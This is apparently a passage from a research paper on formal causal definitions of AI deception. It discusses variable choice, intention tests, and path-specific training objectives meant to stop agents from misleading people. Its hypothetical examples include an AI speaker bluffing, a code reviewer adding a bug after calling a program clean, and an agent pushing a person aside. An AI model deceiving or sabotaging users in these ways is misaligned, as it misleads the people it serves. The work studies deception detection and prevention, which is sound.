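This does not let us set truth separately. No change in the background lets the reviewer truthfully assert that a clean program has a bug, unless the meaning of the words can vary too, in which case the variable stands for a string of words. If we narrow the profile by holding fixed that the war-game speaker is weak, it defends exactly when its signal is false, so even the act and the truth of the signal can't be two variables.

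Relativity helps more with belief. If we hold fixed that a speaker sees its own type correctly, a weak speaker can't believe that it is strong. If its observation could have failed, it can have that false belief, so the belief and the fact can be set separately. The same is true of an agent too capable to be wrong, if it could have been less capable. And if a belief depends on the believer's surroundings as well as its activations, the belief and the activations can vary separately when we allow the surroundings to vary.

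The drawback is that a verdict of deception may also become relative, because the definition requires the speaker to cause the listener's decision. In McDonald's example of this kind of relativity, a prince eats biscuits when he should be watering the Queen's plant, and the plant dies. Eating the biscuits causes the plant's death if he can't do both, because the greenhouse opens only when the biscuits are out on the far side of the palace, but not if he could have done both.

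Suppose the reviewer finds a bug in a program and has time to send the user only one message before the user installs it. It sends a joke. If we hold the one-message limit fixed, sending the joke rules out sending a warning, and so causes the user to install the program. If the reviewer could have sent both, the cause is its failure to warn, and the joke is irrelevant. To know which act to examine for intent, an auditor first has to decide whether the limit could have been different.

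## Which sets of variables pass, and does the verdict of deception depend on the set?

After deciding what could have been different, an auditor chooses which variables to put in the model. A set of variables passes if every combination of their values could occur. The war game is small enough to check each candidate set by counting. To keep the counting simple, a belief is for now either "strong" or "weak", with no third value for having no opinion.

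| Variables | Assignments | Possible | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's type, its act, listener's decision | 8 | 8 | Pass | Someone could override any one and leave the other two alone |
| The same, plus "the signal is true" | 16 | 8 | Fail | The type and the act settle whether the signal is true |
| Speaker's type, listener's belief, "the listener is mistaken" | 8 | 4 | Fail | The type and the belief settle whether the listener is mistaken |
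| Type, act, listener's decision, speaker's belief read from its act | 16 | 8 | Fail | A speaker that defends believes "strong" by definition |
| Type, act, listener's decision, speaker's belief as an internal state | 16 | 16 | Pass | The speaker can misjudge its type and can act against its belief |
| Type, choice of truthfulness, listener's decision | 8 | 8 | Pass | A speaker of either type can signal truly or falsely |

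The variable "the listener is mistaken" covers errors in both directions, but the 2023 definition of deception concerns a false belief in one proposition, such as "the speaker is strong". A variable for that false belief is even worse. If the speaker is strong, the listener can't falsely believe that the speaker is strong, so the variable conflicts with the speaker's type alone.

The crudest way to define belief by behaviour is to read it directly from the speaker's act. The two-part test also considers what the speaker would have done if things had been different, but it has a similar problem, because a speaker that sees its own type can't be wrong about it. The internal state passes only if the speaker can misjudge its own type and the state isn't defined by the acts it leads to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that, with language models, an experimenter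 may also be unable to tell a changed belief from role-play.

### Seven variables and 128 assignments

A full account of a lie seems to need four things: the fact (X), the utterance (M), the speaker's belief (S) and the listener's belief (L). With two values each they have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and all sixteen are possible if both beliefs are internal states. People who talk about lying also use three further notions, which we could add as variables:

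- T is 1 if the utterance is true, that is, if M = X.
- I is 1 if the utterance is insincere, that is, if M ≠ S.
- F is 1 if the listener's belief is false, that is, if L ≠ X.

Seven two-valued variables have 2⁷ = 128 assignments. Only 16 are possible, because X, M, S and L determine the other three variables, and the remaining 112 are contradictions. Giving each belief a third value for "no opinion" leaves the possible share at one in eight (36 of 288), because each of the three derived variables still has two values and so halves the share.

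No two of the sixteen possible assignments differ in only one variable. Changing the type also changes whether the signal is true and whether the listener is mistaken. Changing the speaker's belief also changes whether the signal is sincere. The test for direct causation changes one variable while holding every other variable fixed, so in this model it always involves an impossible assignment.

Removing the utterance and keeping the variables that describe it isn't a reliable fix either. Suppose the variables are the speaker's type, the speaker's belief about it, "true" and "insincere". Any three can take all eight combinations of values, but the four together can't take all sixteen. If a signal is both true and sincere, the speaker must be right about its own type.

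### The three clauses on the sets that pass

Three of the sets in the table pass. The next table shows whether a weak speaker meets the definition of deception under each set. In each model, the speaker follows the policy that is best for it, given what the listener can see.

| Clause | Type, act, decision | With an internal belief | Type, truthfulness, decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker intends the listener not to attack | Yes | Yes, unless it misjudged itself | No |
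| Listener falsely believes it is strong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speaker does not believe it is strong | Yes | Yes, unless it misjudged itself | Yes |
| Verdict | Deceives | Deceives, unless it misjudged itself | Does not deceive |

The first set gives the familiar result that always defending deceives in the one game out of ten when the speaker is weak.

Adding an internal belief to the model changes this slightly. Suppose the speaker misjudges its own type one time in twenty. When a weak speaker thinks it is strong, it defends, and the listener leaves it alone. In the model without the internal belief, this game is the same as any other bluff, so all three clauses hold. In the model with the belief, the third clause fails because the speaker believes the proposition, and the intention clause fails because an honest speaker with the same belief would also have defended. Deception therefore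 occurs in 10% of games under the first model and 9.5% under the second. The intention remains in the other weak games, because always defending is worth 2.9, while an honest speaker that sometimes misjudges itself averages 2.67 if the listener attacks after a retreat and 2.95 if it never attacks.

This difference is small because the error rate is small. For a system that often makes honest mistakes, leaving the internal belief out of the variable set could cause most of them to be misclassified as deception.

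The set with a choice of truthfulness reverses the verdict because it changes what the listener sees. In the real game the listener sees the act, but this set has no variable for the act. To work out the act, the listener would need arrows from both the speaker's type and its truthfulness. It would then see the type directly and attack exactly the weak speakers. A weak speaker would gain nothing from lying, so it would retreat honestly. The speaker would average 2.8, and nobody would have a false belief. If the modeller draws only the arrow from truthfulness, the listener knows whether the signal is honest but not what the signal is.

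The modeller could instead ban the listener from using the type on its own and write in the listener's old policy by hand, so that it attacks exactly when a strong speaker lies or a weak one tells the truth. The bluff then benefits the speaker again and all three clauses hold, but the speaker's behavioural belief changes. When the speaker's decision is an act, a bluffing speaker defends whatever its type, so it has no belief about its type. When the decision is whether to tell the truth, the same speaker lies if it is weak and tells the truth if it is strong. Its choice now responds to its type, so by the two-part test it believes that it is weak. An honest speaker always tells the truth, so its choice no longer responds to its type and it loses its belief.

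The 2023 definition gives the same verdict whether the speaker's behaviour is taken to be the act or the choice to lie, because its third clause only requires that the speaker not believe it is strong. Starace and colleagues' version of the clause for algorithms also requires the algorithm's behaviour to differ if the proposition were true. A speaker that always defends fails this condition if its behaviour is the act and meets it if its behaviour is the choice to lie. The same bluff, with the same payoffs, is therefore deception only under the second description.

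### When an extra variable changes the verdict

Verdicts about actual causes also depend on the variables. This matters for intention because Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Halpern found that when a modeller adds variables while preserving all the relations between the old ones, the verdict on whether something is a cause can switch between yes and no infinitely often. If the definition also takes into account how normal each possibility is, the verdict can switch only once, from yes to no.

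Engineers use fault trees, diagrams of "and" and "or" gates, to trace how small failures combine into large ones. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows that two trees can give different causes even if they always compute the same result from the same basic failures. Its running example is the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring a virtual bell when they see fish waiting at a lock. The operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

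Suppose that the power is out, the public isn't watching and the operator is on duty. Under an early version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, whether the public's inattention caused the lock to stay shut depends on whether the model has a variable for the alert. This version doesn't require the outcome to still hold when you release some of the variables you were holding. Without the alert variable, the inattention is a cause, because if you hold the power on and the operator idle, the lock opens only if the public acts. If you add a variable for "the alert fails", the inattention is no longer a cause. With the power still on and the operator still idle, you can set the new variable to its actual value, meaning the alert did not fail, and the lock opens even though the public isn't watching.

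Caltais and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a feature, since an intermediate gate stands for a real event or subsystem that someone could intervene on. For example, an alert can go missing between the operator and the lock. "The listener is mistaken" looks like another gate in the model, but there is no event between the type, the belief and the mistake that anyone could intervene on. If adding this gate changes a verdict, nothing about the situation justifies the change.

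### Why the 2023 definition mostly avoids the problem

Apart from the utilities, the 2023 definition needs only the type, the act and the listener's decision as variables, because it treats truth and false belief as formulas. The belief test, which concerns what an agent would do if it had observed φ, doesn't require φ to be a variable either. It only gives the agent's decision an extra input, and Ward and colleagues' interventions can do that without setting φ, because they can change which variables a decision depends on.

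The definition of actual cause that Halpern and Hitchcock use also allows more formulas as effects than as causes. An effect can be any combination of statements built with "and", "or" and "not", but a cause has to be a statement about one variable or several such statements joined by "and". A speaker's act can therefore cause its signal to be true, but the signal's truth can't cause anything, because "the signal is true" means "the speaker is strong and defends, or it is weak and retreats", which contains an "or".

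Intended outcomes are even more restricted. In Ward and colleagues' test, they must be values of variables in the model, which is why the first clause mentions the listener's decision and not its error.

### Intending a false belief

Sahbane and colleagues start from the philosophical definition of deception, in which the speaker intends the false belief itself. The survey *AI Deception* drops intention but keeps false belief central. To test either idea by intervening, a modeller has to put "the listener is mistaken" back in the model.

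Whether the war-game speaker can intend the listener's mistake may depend on which variables the modeller uses to define the speaker's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. The speaker gets 2 points if the listener believes it is strong and so holds off. If the modeller makes these points depend on the belief, no arrow runs from the mistake to the utility, and the speaker can't intend the mistake. But a listener believes "strong" exactly when it is right about a strong speaker or wrong about a weak one, so the modeller could make the same 2 points depend on the type and the mistake instead. The path would then exist. The two equations agree on every possible combination of type, belief and mistake, so no experiment could support one over the other.

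If the modeller includes the path, the intention test has to guarantee that the listener is mistaken about a weak speaker even when that speaker follows the honest policy and retreats. The speaker intended the mistake if the guarantee makes honesty worth at least the 2.9 that bluffing earns. There are several ways to provide the guarantee.

| What the experimenter changes | What happens to the honest weak speaker | Average for honesty | Did the bluffer intend the mistake? |
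|---|---|---|---|
| The listener's belief, to "strong" | The listener holds off | 3.0 | Yes |
| The speaker's type, after it has retreated | The listener believes "weak" and attacks | 2.8 | No |
| The speaker's type, before it acts | It is now strong and defends, and the listener is right | None, because the guarantee fails | No answer |

If reinforcements arrive unnoticed after the retreat, the speaker's type changes. The listener's belief that the speaker is weak becomes false, but the listener still attacks. This assumes that the speaker's point for its preferred act depends on its type when it acted. The listener is mistaken in both of the cases that work, but the speaker would welcome only one of them.

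Economists and epidemiologists have the same difficulty with totals. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) discuss totals such as years of education, which combine different kinds of schooling that may affect wages differently. They write the relation between a total and its parts as an equation without a causal arrow, because no experiment can break that relation. They argue that any causal claim about a total assumes a probability distribution over the ways of setting its parts, even if the researcher never mentions one.

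We can apply this to the false belief. Suppose the experimenter guarantees the mistake by changing the belief with probability p, and otherwise by changing the type after the speaker has acted. The speaker counts as intending the mistake if

$$3.0\,p + 2.8\,(1-p) \ge 2.9, \quad\text{that is, if } p \ge 0.5$$

So the verdict depends on a number that describes the experimenter's method, not the speaker. The number matters because one method gives the weak speaker 3 points and the other gives it 1. Beckers and colleagues' disconnection operation requires the modeller to state which method to use. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) likewise recommends stating intervention variables explicitly, because many variables in real data lack a well-defined intervention.

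Ordinary usage favours changing the belief, and the rule against superfluous outcomes supports this in the war game. If we list the type and the listener's belief separately as candidates for what the speaker intends, only the belief remains, because the speaker can't influence the type and so holding it fixed adds nothing.

The rule gives less guidance when the speaker can also change the facts. Suppose the reviewer truthfully tells a user that a program is clean and then adds a bug. The reviewer has made the user's belief false without saying anything untrue. Most people would call this sabotage, not a lie, unless the reviewer planned it all along and meant its report to put the user off guard. An intention test based only on whether the reviewer meant the user to have a false belief treats sabotage and lying alike.

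The answer also depends on whose model we use. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle. He is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are two variables, and either could happen without the other. In an accurate model they are one event. So a set of variables can pass in the agent's model and fail in an accurate one. Ward and colleagues use the agent's model to decide what it intends, so on their account Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, a speaker that wrongly thinks it is strong can intend the listener to believe that it is strong without intending the listener to be wrong.

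### Three repairs and what each one loses

**Turning derived variables into formulas** gives up the least, and the 2023 definition does this. The speaker can still cause the listener to be mistaken. But the speaker can't intend the mistake and no one can intervene on it, and these are the reasons for wanting it as a variable.

**Related variables can be merged into one with more values.** Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a homeowner with a stuck front door and a sensitive burglar alarm. Any push sets off the alarm, but only a solid push opens the door. One variable with three values (no push, a normal push, a solid push) can replace "pushes" and "pushes hard" without allowing a hard push that isn't a push. Utterances can be treated the same way. A variable with the values "reports a bug", "reports that it is clean" and "says nothing" replaces separate variables for whether the reviewer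 spoke and what it said, and it allows for deception by omission.

Merging works less well for truth. To remove the contradictions among the type, the act and "the signal is true", you would have to merge the type and the act into one variable with four values, such as "weak and defends". But a causal game keeps chance variables separate from decisions, and chance decides the type while the speaker decides the act. You could no longer ask what the speaker would have done if it had been strong, so the intention and belief tests would both stop working. According to *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), clustering variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the interventions the modeller allows. The type and the act don't, because when a weak speaker defends, changing its type to strong still leaves the listener holding off, but changing its act to a retreat makes the listener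 attack.

**A derived variable can be replaced with a separable source.** Halpern and Hitchcock, for example, replace "the train is on the left track" with "the left track is blocked". In models of deception, a variable for the listener's belief can replace one for its mistake, and a variable for an instruction to be honest can replace one for truthfulness. But a speaker might want the listener to be wrong whatever the truth is, and no single belief represents that. In the number game, the speaker sometimes wants a bet that is one too high, whatever the number is.

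The intention test works here because it can fix an outcome separately in each setting. The setting determines the number, so holding the listener's bet at its actual value in each setting also guarantees that the bet is wrong. We lose this guarantee only if the speaker can also influence the fact, because whether the bet is wrong then depends on the fact as well as on the listener's belief.

The source can also be hard to find and measure. An instruction to be honest doesn't ensure a true report, and a listener's beliefs may be as hard to observe as a speaker's. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that scientists should justify their choice of variables by the limits of the measurements, data and modelling techniques they have. By that standard, an auditor with only transcripts has good reason to use formulas, while one who can read a model's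 activations has some reason to include an internal belief.

### Cutting a path that runs through a definition

One method of training an AI system not to deceive removes a path from the causal graph. Sahbane and colleagues tested the version in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy for a motivated agent to do harm by influencing it. Political beliefs may be an example. Farquhar and colleagues reward the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part, so the agent gains nothing by changing that part.

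For example, in a small game, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 points but a person is blocking it, and the long way is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent learns from a simulation in which the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing achieves nothing there, so the agent learns to take the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent notices and takes the short way.

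In training, the designer must give the delicate variable a value, which Farquhar and colleagues call its natural value. The designer can freeze it at its starting value, use a rule for how it normally changes, or simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy. In each case, the value must not depend on the agent's own action.

The person's position is a good variable to treat this way, because someone can be on the path whatever else is true. Suppose a designer wants to let an AI system influence what people believe but not mislead them. This aim is attractive because, as Sahbane and colleagues point out, cutting every path to the listener also stops the system from persuading, teaching or coordinating with people. The obvious idea is to make "the listener is mistaken" the delicate variable and cut only the path through it.

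What the system then learns in the war game depends on which of the two equivalent equations the designer wrote for the speaker's utility.

- If the 2 points depend on the listener's decision, no arrow runs from the mistake to the utility. Cutting the path through the mistake removes nothing, and the speaker learns to bluff, for an average of 2.9.
- If the 2 points depend on the type and the mistake, the designer sets the mistake to "no" during training. A strong speaker then gets its 2 points and a weak one doesn't, whatever either of them does. The only thing left to gain is the point for the preferred act, so the speaker learns to be honest.

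The two equations agree in every situation that can occur, but the training simulation also includes impossible ones. When a weak speaker defends and the listener believes it, the simulation records the listener as not mistaken. The equations give different rewards in this contradictory case, and that difference trains the system.

Even the more favourable equation doesn't preserve teaching. In the number game, setting "mistaken" to "no" makes the simulated listener bet correctly whatever the speaker reports. The speaker therefore gets the same reward for every report and learns nothing, as happened when Sahbane and colleagues cut the path to the listener's decision.

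A designer who wants a cut with a clear meaning has to make it at the sources. In the war game, that means cutting the arrow from the act to the listener's belief or decision. If the speaker can also change the fact, there is a second path. For example, a reviewer with permission to edit programs could make a user's belief false by adding a bug, even if the path through the user's belief were cut. Cutting both paths would stop the reviewer from adding bugs, but also from fixing them for the user's benefit.

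Shielding, the other method that Sahbane and colleagues tried, does better in the number game because it never has to set a derived variable. Its checking program evaluates only the formulas for truth and false belief, so an honest policy that influences the listener passes. However, the program has to test every setting, which Sahbane and colleagues expect to become intractable in larger problems, and it needs a safe policy to start from.

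Cutting a path removes the incentive to cause an effect, but the effect may still occur. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users come to like whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A speaker trained this way could leave its listeners with false beliefs as a side effect. By the 2023 definition, it would not be deceiving them, because it would not intend to cause their decisions. By the definition in *AI Deception*, it would be deceiving them if its signals misled them systematically and to its own benefit.
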